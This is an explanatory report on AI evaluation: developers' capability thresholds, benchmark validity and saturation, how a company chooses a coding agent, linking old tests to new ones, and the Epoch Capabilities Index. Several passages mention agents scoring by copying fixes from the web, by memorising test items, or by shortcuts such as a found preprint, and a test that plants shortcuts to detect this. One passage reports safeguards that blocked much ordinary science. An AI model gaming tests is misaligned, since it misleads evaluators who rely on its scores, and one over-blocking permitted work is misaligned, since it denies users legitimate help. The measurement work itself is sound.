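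OpenAI appears to choose its tests by which capability threshold is still uncertain for the system in question. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) separates the tests OpenAI uses to judge a threshold from "additional informational assessments". For biology, the card has sections on both the High and Critical levels. For cybersecurity it covers only Critical, presumably because the High level is no longer in doubt, and for AI self-improvement it covers only High.

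### How Anthropic judged its recent models

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has reached CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It has reached CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new one.

Anthropic has treated its recent leading models as CB-1 but not CB-2, though it has become less confident in that judgment. In June 2026, it called its decision that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, reaches the same conclusion "with some uncertainty". For CB-2, Anthropic used tests run by people and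 two automated tests, one on designing RNA sequences and one on predicting whether altered virus shells would still package their contents. It released the public version, Fable 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor.

In that assessment, a version of Mythos 5.1 trained only to be helpful scored within the range for a harmful-manipulation threshold on a simulated influence campaign. Anthropic set the result aside as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people. This is a fair reading of a pass on an easy test, but in the Bayes example a pass still more than doubled the probability of danger. An inconclusive result is therefore a reason to run a harder test, preferably with real people.

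Anthropic relied heavily on a comparison with Mythos 5.1 when it assessed Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 says that its results differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1's and that it still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic kept the expanded biological safeguards. For cybersecurity, it chose a temporarily wider safety margin, and Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that most cyber requests go to the older Opus 4.8 instead.

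The comparison saves work, but any mistake about Mythos 5.1 carries over to Opus 5.5. A series of models could also cross a threshold through several improvements that each look minor. Anthropic can limit this risk by comparing each new model with the threshold as well as with the previous model.

Outside checks have been narrower than these decisions. METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and tested it on five tasks to learn whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's AI research. METR says it didn't set out to verify compliance with any specific threshold. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) similarly argue in *EvalSafetyGap* that system cards can be authoritative about a developer's stated procedure without being independent evidence that its model is safer than another.

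### The case for acting without proof

Neither company waited for proof of danger before adding safeguards. A simple calculation shows why this can be sensible. Let *C* be the cost of safeguards and *L* the harm they would prevent if the system is capable. Safeguards are worth having when

probability that the system is capable > C / L

If the harm is 20 times the cost, the limit is 5%. A system that fails the cheap test in the Bayes example has a 2% chance of being capable, which is below the limit. A system that passes has a 44% chance, which is far above it. A pass is therefore enough to justify safeguards, even though it is poor evidence that the system is dangerous. Real harms are much harder to estimate, and the case for precaution is strongest where a mistake could kill many people and nobody could undo it.

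Safeguards can hinder legitimate users. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85% so that it would stop fewer harmless ones. Anthropic continued to block work such as virology and toxicology that could serve both medicine and weapons. The size of the cut suggests that the original safeguards were blocking a lot of ordinary science.

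### The objection that precaution replaces measurement

The same calculation shows how precaution can lead developers to stop measuring. If a model passes the cheap test, the costlier test would move the probability to either 14% or 93%. Both are above 5%, so the developer would apply the safeguards either way and has little reason to pay for the second test.

That reasoning no longer holds when there is a further decision to make. The loss from withholding a model altogether might be half as large as the harm prevented, which would put the limit for that step at 50%. The result of the more expensive test would then determine whether to withhold the model. Governments and outside researchers also need to know how capable a system is, even when the developer has already chosen its safeguards.

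The problem is more serious at the highest thresholds. Anthropic can treat a model as CB-1 without proof that it is, because the company already has safeguards for that level. But to decide that the model is below CB-2, Anthropic has to show that it lacks a capability, which requires tests that a CB-2 model would pass and this one fails. *Section 2*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that the model saturated many of the concrete evaluations. It adds that Anthropic's February 2026 policy put less emphasis on yes-or-no capability thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) records changes to the thresholds for new biological and chemical weapons and for automated AI research. Overall assessments can use evidence that no single test captures, but outsiders find them harder to check, especially when the thresholds change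 as well.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model in February but argued that the process behind the decision was breaking down. In *Claude Opus 5*, written in July, thezvi accepted the comparison with Mythos as reasonable but complained that the tests of autonomy were "fully saturated" and that Anthropic showed no sign of replacing them.

That complaint is about a particular set of tests and doesn't show that developers have generally stopped measuring. OpenAI moved from "cannot rule out" to a firm classification of Astra in less than a month, using tests closer to the harm, and Anthropic ran automated tests specifically for CB-2. A developer can take precautions and still measure if it applies safeguards first, then commits to a date for the next test and states in advance which results would make it tighten or loosen the safeguards.

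## Decide how far past evidence carries over and choose the tests

The payment company has until the end of November to choose a coding agent, and the models behind its candidates may be only days old. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new leading models between 9 and 18 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Nearly all the evidence about coding benchmarks comes from older systems, so the company has to assume that a test that worked on those systems will work on the new ones.

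Nobody can prove this in advance. Benjamin Recht, who co-wrote the study that rebuilt the ImageNet test, writes in argmin's *Benchmarking Culture* that no formal proof can show that a model will work on new examples, and that machine learning is "fueled by pure induction". Trusting an old test on a new generation of models is also an induction, usually from very few cases. Suppose a test has ranked systems correctly in each of *k* generations. If we start with no idea how often such tests succeed, Laplace's rule of succession gives

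probability of success next time = (k + 1) / (k + 2)

That is 80% after three generations and 92% after ten. The rule also assumes that the next generation is the same kind of case as the earlier ones, which is uncertain when systems change quickly.

### What has to stay the same

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the logic of such arguments in one line:

M(F) ∧ A → I

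Here M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, A is a list of assumptions, and I is the conclusion. If the measurements and assumptions are right, the conclusion follows. Their procedure is to state the conclusion, list the assumptions it needs, look for evidence for and against each, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

Freiesleben and Zezulka apply this to ImageNet. They conclude only that models that rank higher on ImageNet will tend to rank higher on other image tasks. They don't treat a model's error rate on the benchmark as its error rate at classifying images in general, because 120 of the benchmark's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, about a fifth of the images have more than one plausible label, and accuracy drops sharply when the images change even slightly.

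Moritz Hardt gives further evidence on whether model rankings carry over to new data in *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, a summary of his book from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web data and made it as unlike ImageNet as they could, except in size. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order. Results were less consistent in a study of 16 models that Freiesleben and Zezulka cite, where the correlation between ImageNet scores and results on other image tasks was 0.55, rising to 0.86 for large datasets.

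Language models, unlike the designs compared on ImageNot, don't all have the same training data, so a worse one may score higher because it "crammed better for the test", as Hardt puts it. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025) measured this effect across 61 models and 24 benchmarks. The released models' order on one benchmark was a poor guide to their order on another. The rankings agreed significantly better when the researchers first gave every model the same training for each benchmark. A company comparing finished agents can't equalise their training, so it has less reason than the ImageNet researchers to expect the order to carry over.

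Freiesleben and Zezulka's formula covers models that somebody has already tested. Extending the conclusion to a new system takes three more assumptions. This list is a synthesis of the evidence on benchmarks, not an established standard:

- The new system's ability is within the range the test can measure.
- The new system earns its score in the same way as the earlier ones.
- The link between scores and results outside the test has been stable over several generations.

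If the company thinks the assumptions are 95%, 70% and 70% likely, each given the ones before it, the chance that all three hold is only 47%. Scores that are wrong can sometimes still rank the agents correctly. For instance, if every agent copies fixes from the web equally often, all their scores will be too high, but the best agent may still come first.

### How each assumption fails

SvelteBench, a small test of code for the Svelte web framework, no longer reliably separates strong models. Thirty-one models score 100% on it. A compressed version of Qwen3.6 with 27 billion parameters ties with Claude Opus 5.5 at 93.3%, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 has a perfect score. These scores don't show that the small model codes as well as Opus 5.5, or that Opus has got worse.

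A change in how systems earn their scores is harder to notice. Blocking web access on SWE-Bench Pro hardly affected Claude Opus 4.6's score but cut Opus 4.8's by 14 points, so a clean result for one model didn't carry over to a later one. Evaluators need to repeat this check for each new model. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) offers one way to do so, by planting shortcuts in command-line tasks so that a program can detect when an agent has used one.

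Unequal preparation may also explain why Cursor's model Composer 2.5 nearly matches Opus 4.8 on one coding benchmark but falls well behind on another. On CursorBench 3.1, which Cursor builds from real sessions in its own code editor, Composer scored 63.2% and Opus scored 63.8%. On SWE-Bench Pro without web access, Composer trailed Opus by 19 points. The scores alone don't show whether Cursor is better placed than its rivals to train a model on sessions like those in CursorBench, or whether CursorBench rewards skills that SWE-Bench Pro misses.

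A new kind of system can break the link between benchmark scores and usefulness, as weather forecasting shows. GraphCast, a neural network, was the first machine learning model to beat the leading physics-based system on several measures in the WeatherBench benchmark. But Freiesleben and Zezulka explain that its longer-range forecasts are often blurry, because a forecast that blends possible outcomes has a lower average error. The usual measures also penalise a model too little for missing storms. An energy company used to choosing physics-based forecasts by their error could therefore be misled if it judged GraphCast the same way.

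The equivalent evidence for coding agents is limited because METR's comparison of test results with maintainers' judgements stops at Claude Sonnet 4.5. The comparison can't support the third assumption for the agents on sale now.

### What to expect from a test without a record

When a benchmark is new, an evaluator can use similar benchmarks to estimate how many of its tasks are faulty. Audits and reviews have estimated that about 6% to 23% of tasks are faulty in SWE-bench Verified, 27% to 35% in SWE-Bench Pro, and 31% in Terminal-Bench 2.0. An evaluator might therefore expect about 20% of the tasks in a new coding benchmark to be faulty before reading any of them.

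That guess should give way as evidence comes in. One way to do this is to treat it as if reviewers had already read 15 tasks and found 3 of them faulty, which puts the true share somewhere between 5% and 43% with 95% probability. If reviewers then read *n* randomly chosen tasks and find *f* faulty, the estimate becomes

expected share of faulty tasks = (3 + f) / (15 + n)

If 2 of the 40 tasks are faulty, the estimate falls to 9%, with a 95% interval from 3% to 18%. If 12 are faulty, it rises to 27%. The starting figures of 3 and 15 are a judgement call, and someone who trusts the old audits less should use smaller numbers in the same proportion.

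The audits are a less reliable guide to other benchmarks because audited benchmarks aren't a random sample. People mostly audit popular benchmarks, and often start when the scores look wrong, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. A typical benchmark may therefore be better than the audits suggest, but an obscure one may have had far less checking before release. Wang and colleagues used a broader but less certain automated audit and estimated the flaw rate for coding benchmarks at 14.1%.

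A benchmark maker's description of its own precautions shouldn't change the estimate much. The makers of *SWE-Bench Pro* used three stages of human checking and chose public code under strict copyleft licences to discourage developers from training on it. OpenAI still judged about 30% of the public tasks to be broken. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) notes that OpenAI also acknowledged evidence of memorisation on the benchmark in its launch notes for GPT-5.5.

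Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to come with an audit trail showing what reviewers found and removed, which unstated requirements the tests assume, what the makers did about leaks, and a second score on any cleaner part of the benchmark. Such evidence should change an evaluator's expectation. Ganhotra would apply the same standard to developers' internal benchmarks. OpenAI, for example, reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)" without disclosing what the benchmark contains. A buyer should treat that score as evidence of unknown value rather than as weak evidence in the model's favour.

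Past benchmarks also suggest how long a new one will be useful at the frontier. In the study by Akhtar and colleagues, 42.9% of the benchmarks less than two years old already had high or very high saturation. According to *BYOB*, models passed the level of non-expert humans on GLUE, an early language test, within a year of its release in 2018. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, Lambert (2026) suggests one reason is that developers have a much clearer idea of how to raise scores than of how to create meaningful tests at the frontier.

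So a popular new benchmark might have about a 40% chance of failing to separate the best models at some point in its first two years. This estimate is rough because the saturation index behind it is rough, and it applies only to the best models.

### Five benchmarks and three kinds of system

The table gives separate ratings of five coding benchmarks for small open models, mid-level models such as last year's leaders, and frontier agents on work that takes a person hours. "Order" means a benchmark can help rank systems by their ability to write and fix code. "Level" would mean its score also predicts the share of real tasks a system will complete.

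| Benchmark | Standing in November 2026 | Small open models | Mid-level models | Frontier agents, multi-hour work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Old and widely exposed | Order, within one developer's models | Not usable | Not usable |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI stopped reporting it in February | Order | Order, wide gaps only | Not usable |
| SWE-Bench Pro, public tasks | OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July | Order, with the web closed | Order, with the web closed | Not usable |
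| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | In current use | Unknown | Order, wide gaps only | Order, wide gaps only |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | In current use | Unknown | Unknown | Order, provisionally |

These ratings are judgements, and a model's score matters more than its size. Some small open models now do as well as much larger ones. Arab48's *رغم تقدمها* (2026) describes a new test of 273 coding requests in which a 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.8 model fully completed 15% and GPT-5.6 Sol 14.3%. Researchers at Alibaba, which makes Qwen, led the test, so outsiders should confirm the result. Still, an evaluator should use the mid-level column for any open model that already passes most of a benchmark's tasks.

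HumanEval's short problems are still useful to a developer who is comparing its own small models and knows what they trained on. Scores are harder to compare between developers because their models may have seen the same or similar problems in training. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan that measured how closely problems from HumanEval and a similar test, MBPP, resembled models' training data. Models' performance differed by 32% to 62.5% between the most similar and least similar problems.

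The rating for SWE-bench Verified gets worse from left to right because its faulty tasks could explain a larger share of a stronger model's failures. According to the Center for AI Safety, SWE-Bench Pro includes tasks in Go and TypeScript, the payment company's two languages. But the best scores on it are now higher than the share of its tasks that OpenAI considers sound. The company can't just drop the broken tasks because, according to Ganhotra, OpenAI didn't publish its verdict on each task.

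Terminal-Bench has fixed faulty tasks and removed those that models had saturated, and the remaining tasks vary widely in difficulty. Its weakness is that it has few tasks. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* lists 66 for version 4.1, each attempted three times. With that many tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of up to 6 points, so a small lead is weak evidence of a real difference.

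FrontierCode comes closest to the company's claim, because it tests whether agents write code that is fit to merge. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Cognition says that project maintainers picked the tasks by hand and that the benchmark makes 81% fewer grading errors than other leading benchmarks. Because Cognition sells its own coding agent, Devin, it is safer to start from the 20% expectation until outsiders have audited the tasks. Published scores also need care, because Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* shows each model at its best reasoning effort and in whichever harness ran it, which could cost well over the budget of $5 per task.

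The table doesn't give levels because a score depends on how the test counts success and which tasks its makers chose, and neither is likely to match the company's definition. In the test Arab48 describes, GPT-6 Astra met 69.9% of the requirements on average but completed only 26.4% of the tasks in full. The test's makers had also picked requests on which people had visibly struggled with AI tools, so even the lower figure is weak evidence of how well the model handles ordinary bug reports.

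### Combining what is left

The company should remove unsuitable tests before it sets weights, and keep low weights for tests that are noisy but fair. If it averaged SWE-Bench Pro equally with two sound benchmarks, the 14 points that Opus 4.8 gained from open web access would raise the model's average by 4.7 points. Cutting the benchmark's weight to 10% would still leave a gain of 1.4 points, which could be enough to reverse the order of two agents with close scores.

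The remaining tests should have different weaknesses. Suppose two tests each misjudge the gap between two agents by a typical error of σ, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. The typical error of their average is

σ × √((1 + ρ) / 2)

If two tests each have an error of 5 points, their average has an error of 3.5 points when the errors are unrelated, but 4.7 points when they correlate at 0.8. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro both use public projects with public fixes and grade patches with hidden tests. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between either one and a set of private, human-graded tasks.

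When good tests disagree, the company should report the disagreement, because an average can hide the most useful information. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at the top of a general index of model ability, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. On Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers, the leader depended on the type of work. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) gives Carbon a 24-point lead overall and Fable a 55-point lead in front-end development, though with Fable at slightly different effort settings.

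Both gaps are larger than the published error margins would explain. On the usual scale for such ratings, they mean that voters would prefer Carbon's answer about 53% of the time overall and Fable's about 58% of the time for front-end work. A web developer and someone who wants a general assistant could reasonably choose different models, even though a single average would make the two look about equal.

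### The argument over a single index

There is still a good case for using one index. Zhu found that the average of a model's scores on other benchmarks explained about 77% of the variation in scores on tests of paid work. An average is also less noisy than any of its parts. And an index with fixed parts makes it harder for researchers to pick, from many benchmarks, the ones that flatter their own models, a problem Freiesleben and Zezulka mention as the "Benchmark Lottery".

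The case against starts with a problem from voting theory. Hardt compares tests to voters who each rank the models, and says that adding weak models to popular combined benchmarks can change the order of the leaders. For example, if agent A beats agent B on two tests and B beats A on a third, their places add up to 4 for A and 5 for B, so A leads with the lower total. Two weak agents then join. They finish behind both A and B on the first two tests but between them on the third, where all the scores are close. A drops to fourth on that test and its total rises to 6, so B now leads with 5, although neither A nor B has changed.

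An index can avoid this problem by averaging the scores themselves. Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index does this, giving equal weight to FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Atlas-QnA, a set of questions about existing code. But equal weights may not suit the buyer. If one agent scores 15 points higher than another on SWE-Atlas-QnA, 5 points lower on FrontierCode and the same on Terminal-Bench, it leads the index by 3.3 points, even though the payment company wants an agent to write patches.

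The benchmarks in the index also change. Version 1.3 averaged DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench v2 and SWE-Atlas-QnA, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarks de agentes de programación*. By version 2.1, FrontierCode had replaced DeepSWE, so a difference between an old score and a new one may come entirely from the change of benchmark. Artificial Analysis publishes the separate scores alongside the index because agents perform differently on the three kinds of work, according to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*.

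An index is good enough for narrowing a long list of agents of very different strength to a few. The separate scores are more useful for choosing between the last two or three, whose averages will be close.

### The team's own tasks

Neither kind of score can replace tasks from the company's own work, because only those tasks measure the merge rate in its claim. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) is a recent example of how to build such a set. Specific Labs licensed private production code from real companies and ran each of eight combinations of model and harness 80 times across ten tasks. The best combination succeeded in 38.8% of its runs. That score would have a standard error of about 5 points if all ten tasks were equally hard, but about 15 points if the agent always solved or always failed each task. Adding more tasks would have reduced the uncertainty more than repeating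 the same ones.

The news outlet VentureBeat ran a smaller test, described in Playtech's *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI*. VentureBeat planted five kinds of bug in its own survey software and gave each model three attempts at each. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 10 of its 15 attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 9, Kimi K3.1 Pro passed 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 4. All four models fixed the easiest bug every time and none fixed the hardest, so the whole difference came from the other three bugs. The results are weak evidence that the Claude models do better than the other two, and they don't show whether Fable or Opus is better. Those two differed much more in cost, with Fable averaging $5.93 per attempt, which is over the payment company's limit, and Opus averaging $1.93.

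The payment company should therefore collect a little over 80 different old bugs and feature requests, with a spread of difficulty, and give all of them to all three agents. It can then check whether each agent meets the required 60% merge rate and compare the agents task by task. Suppose both frontier agents score well above 60%, and on 20 of the tasks one succeeds and the other fails. If one agent succeeds on 15 of those 20 and the other on 5, the first is probably better, since equally good agents would produce a split at least that uneven only 4% of the time. They would produce a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 about 12% of the time, so that result would be too weak to show which agent is better.

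In that case the evidence supports buying either agent, but it doesn't support the part of the written claim about the chosen agent being better than the others. The company can narrow its claim, as Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend, and buy the cheaper agent. Its rule against buying on unclear evidence was meant to avoid an agent that falls short of 60%, and both agents reach 60%.

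## Re-check the choice as systems change

The payment company will sign a one-year contract, but the agent may change during that time. The vendor can switch to a newer model, change the harness or add a web tool, and any of these could make the merge rate differ from the one the company measured in November. The public benchmarks the company used to narrow its list will change too. The company needs a routine for noticing changes and working out whether they come from the agent or the test.

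### What to record when adopting a test

The record should include the written claim, the test version, the harness and budget, the model's settings, the faults found so far, and a date for the next review. It should also list exactly which tasks ran. Epoch AI uses only 484 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, because the other 16 don't run reliably on its infrastructure. The published score for GPT-5 came from 477 tasks, and the one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 489. Epoch AI calculates that leaving out its 16 tasks could change a score by at most 3.2 points, and expects the real effect to be far smaller. But a 3.2-point change could reverse the ranking of two models with close scores, and nobody can rule that out without the list of tasks.

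Evaluators can grade saved outputs again when a benchmark's grading changes. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis moved from Terminal-Bench 4.0 to 4.1, which has the same 66 tasks but corrected grading programs. It ran the new graders on its agents' saved work, so any difference in scores came from the grading. Where the new graders couldn't process an attempt, or where the result changed only because grading varies between runs, Artificial Analysis kept the old score.

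The evaluator should also keep at least two reference systems that it can rerun unchanged. Saved copies of open-weight models are best, since no vendor can update them.

### Events that call for a review

Reviews on a fixed date catch gradual changes, but some events call for an immediate review. The table combines the checks covered so far and is not an official standard.

| Event | What may have gone wrong | First thing to check |
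|---|---|---|
| A new generation of models | The test is now too easy | How many tasks still separate the systems |
| New tools or training methods | Systems earn their scores in a different way | Transcripts, and a rerun with the new tool switched off |
| A sudden jump in scores | A leak, or a change in the harness or grader | Whether the reference systems' scores also moved |
| A change in the rankings | Unequal preparation, or only noise | The results task by task |
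| A new audit | Faulty tasks explain many of the failures | The comparison without those tasks |

These alarms will sometimes go off when the agent's performance hasn't changed. Suppose the company tests its agent on 80 tasks in November and 80 different ones in May, and the agent's true merge rate is 70% both times. The second result will be at least 5 points lower than the first about a quarter of the time. Running a full review after every 5-point drop would therefore waste a lot of work. A drop of 14 points or more would occur by chance only about once in 40 comparisons.

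After the purchase, the company will also have better evidence than any test, because its reviewers will be deciding every day whether to merge the agent's patches. With 300 patches in a quarter, the merge rate would have a standard error of less than 3 percentage points. But developers may give the agent harder jobs as they come to trust it, and the merge rate would then fall even if the agent were as good as before. Rerunning a fixed set of old tasks would show whether the agent had become worse or the jobs had become harder.

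### Repair, restrict or retire

If a review finds a problem, the evaluator can repair the test, restrict its use or retire it. Repair makes sense when reviewers can fix the faulty tasks and the rest are still hard enough. Restriction means keeping the test for weaker systems or a narrower claim. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" but still shows its scores, and *Included benchmarks* still lists it as an input to Epoch AI's index of general capability. The same list includes GSM8K and HellaSwag, which are too easy for the latest models but still help to place older ones. An evaluator should retire a test when it no longer supports any claim that matters, or when repairing it would cost more than replacing it.

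The maintainers of a public benchmark decide on repairs, but each user has to decide whether to keep trusting it, and users can disagree. The Center for AI Safety adopted SWE-Bench Pro for its public dashboard as "a clearer signal of advanced coding capabilities", while OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the same test. A benchmark's place on a well-known dashboard is therefore weak evidence that it is sound.

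Within an organisation, the person accountable for the claim should make the decision, using rules written before the new scores arrive. At the payment company, that could be the head of the development team. A developer who had argued for buying a particular agent would be a poor choice, because retiring the test might hide that agent's failures.

### Link the old test to the new one

A replacement test produces scores that nobody can compare directly with the old ones. Linking solves this by placing both tests on one scale, using systems that have taken both (bridging models) or items that appear in both. The simplest version uses the item response curve without separate slopes, so each test has only a difficulty D and each model only a capability C:

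ln(score / (1 − score)) = C − D

The left side is the log-odds of the score. For a model that takes both tests, C is the same on both, so its log-odds on the old test minus its log-odds on the new one gives the difference in difficulty. Here are the results for two bridging models.

| Bridging model | Old test | New test | Log-odds, old | Log-odds, new | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 2.197 | −1.386 | 3.583 |
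| B | 80% | 10% | 1.386 | −2.197 | 3.583 |

For both models, the new test is 3.583 log-odds units harder than the old one. Suppose model C has taken only the new test and scored 60%. Its log-odds are 0.405 on the new test and should be 0.405 + 3.583 = 3.988 on the old one, or a score of about 98%.

Predicting in the other direction, from the old test to the new one, works much less well. If a model gets 196 of 200 items right on the old test (98%), its true score could plausibly be anywhere from 95% to 99%. That range corresponds to scores from about 35% to 73% on the new test, even if the link between the tests is exact. Evaluators should therefore run the bridging models on both tests while the old test can still separate them.

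The calculation also assumes that scores on both tests rise equally steeply with capability. This equal-slope version is called the Rasch model. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* gives "test-free measurement" as one reason for the model's special status, meaning that the estimated gap between two systems doesn't depend on which items they took.

Real benchmarks often violate this assumption. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares ARC-AGI with WeirdML, a machine learning benchmark of the same estimated difficulty. A model has to gain about 13 points of general capability to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, but about 35 points to do the same on WeirdML.

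In the worked example, models A and B are 0.81 units apart on both tests, which is what equal slopes would produce. But if each test has 200 items, the standard error of each gap is about 0.3, so the new test could have twice the slope of the old one. Bridging models that are further apart would be a better check. Model C is stronger than both A and B, so its predicted 98% depends on the curve keeping the same shape beyond the models used to link the tests.

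### When a bridging model disagrees

Suppose a third bridging model, D, scores 90% on the old test like model A, but 40% on the new one instead of 20%. Its scores imply a difference in difficulty of 2.60, almost a full unit below the other two estimates. With 200 items per test, a disagreement that large would be unlikely to come from chance alone, and averaging the three estimates would hide it.

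Model D may have seen some of the new test's answers, or its developer may have trained it more heavily on similar tasks. Or the test may have changed between the runs. Rerunning model A from a saved copy helps to distinguish these explanations. If A still scores about 20%, the evaluator should look into D. If A now scores 35%, the test conditions have changed, because A is the same model as before. The harness may give more help, the grader may be more lenient, or, if the test allows web access, someone may have posted the answers online.

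Evaluators can also look for drift in single items. Suppose models of a certain strength usually have a 20% chance of solving a particular task, but nine out of ten new models of that strength solve it. On a test with 500 equally hard tasks, chance would hardly ever produce even one such result. Five successes out of ten would give little reason for suspicion, because about 16 of the 500 tasks would have at least five successes by chance. Both estimates assume that the models succeed or fail independently, and related models often don't.

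The evaluator should then compare the task with others like it. If those have also become easier, the models have probably improved at that kind of work. If only this task has, a leaked answer or a faulty grader is more likely, and the transcripts may show which.

A task can also become easy without anyone leaking its answer. In 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem that no model had solved before on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, the model appeared to have found a 2011 preprint that gave it a shortcut. The answer may well have been right, but solving the problem this way was weaker evidence of the mathematical skill the problem's author wanted to test.

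### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI applies the same idea to dozens of benchmarks at once. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a joint project with Google DeepMind, which funded it. The method treats each whole benchmark as an item in the two-parameter response model, with its own difficulty and slope, and finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores together. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be placed on one scale if a chain of other models connects their benchmarks. This allows comparisons between models released years apart.

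The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the regularly updated version and covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Epoch AI now estimates a range of plausible values for each model and publishes the average with a 90% interval. It includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90% after Epoch AI adjusts them for guessing and known errors.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the index's single number can't fully describe a model. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its overall capability predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, a test that involves images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher. The payment company should therefore give more weight to coding scores than to a small lead on the general index.

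A single capability score can still be informative. Capability on this scale predicted the logarithm of METR's time horizons with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data. But METR's time horizons are now among the index's 59 inputs, so repeating this comparison with the current index would be partly circular.

A model's index value can change even when nobody has tested it again, partly because Epoch AI estimates model values and benchmark difficulties together. When a hard benchmark is new, most models score close to zero on it, and Ho and colleagues expect this to make the benchmark look harder than it is. Results from stronger models later improve the data, and the estimated difficulty falls. Every earlier model that scored, say, 20% on the benchmark then gets less credit for that result. If the estimated difficulty falls by 4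 points and the benchmark is one of eight that count equally towards a model's value, that value drops by about half a point.

The anchors can also move other models. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and calculates everyone else's position from those two:

index = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

Suppose the underlying estimates are 1.80 for Sonnet, 2.60 for GPT-5 and 3.00 for a newer model, which gives the newer model an index of 160. If new data raise GPT-5's estimate to 2.65, GPT-5 stays at 150 by definition, but the newer model falls to about 158. Epoch AI warns that a model's value may shift slightly even when its own data haven't changed, and that it may revisit the two anchors. A reader comparing two models should take both values from the same edition.

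The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the split adds no new questions. Separate indices can also be hard to compare. According to public notes on Epoch AI, Anthropic built an internal version of the index using mostly private benchmarks, but too few results overlap with the public data for its values to be comparable with Epoch AI's.

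An index like this can also help detect sudden changes in the rate of progress. In simulations with moderate noise, Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling of that rate within two or three months. But when they simulated steady progress, the method still falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. In the real data, it detected a speedup by a factor of 1.95 around April 2024, just short of their threshold of 2. With so many false positives, a detected acceleration can justify further investigation but isn't enough to conclude that progress sped up.

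### The FrontierMath correction

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were right but wanted humans to check them before it released new scores. The notice gave users a month's warning to be careful with the old scores.

The corrected version came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. The final share was higher than the first warning had suggested.

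Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models ranked in a similar order on the new version of the benchmark but all scored higher. People who used the old version to find the best maths model were therefore probably not misled by much, but anyone who took a model's score as the share of such problems it could solve would have underestimated the model.

Comparisons over time are harder to rescue. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 of the old version, and Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the new one. Part of that 37-point gap comes from the repairs. For its index, Epoch AI adjusts old scores so that the highest achievable score counts as 100%. With an error rate of 43% in Tiers 1–3, the adjustment would be

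adjusted score = 50% / (1 − 0.43) ≈ 88%

By this estimate, GPT-5.4 Pro would have done about as well as Fable 5. But the adjustment assumes that a model always fails a faulty problem and that the sound problems are as hard as the repaired ones. If GPT-5.4 Pro matched some wrong reference answers, or if the sound problems were easier, 88% is too high. Comparing the two models reliably requires running both on the new version. When Epoch AI has a model's scores on both versions, its index uses only the new score, which also avoids counting largely the same problems twice.

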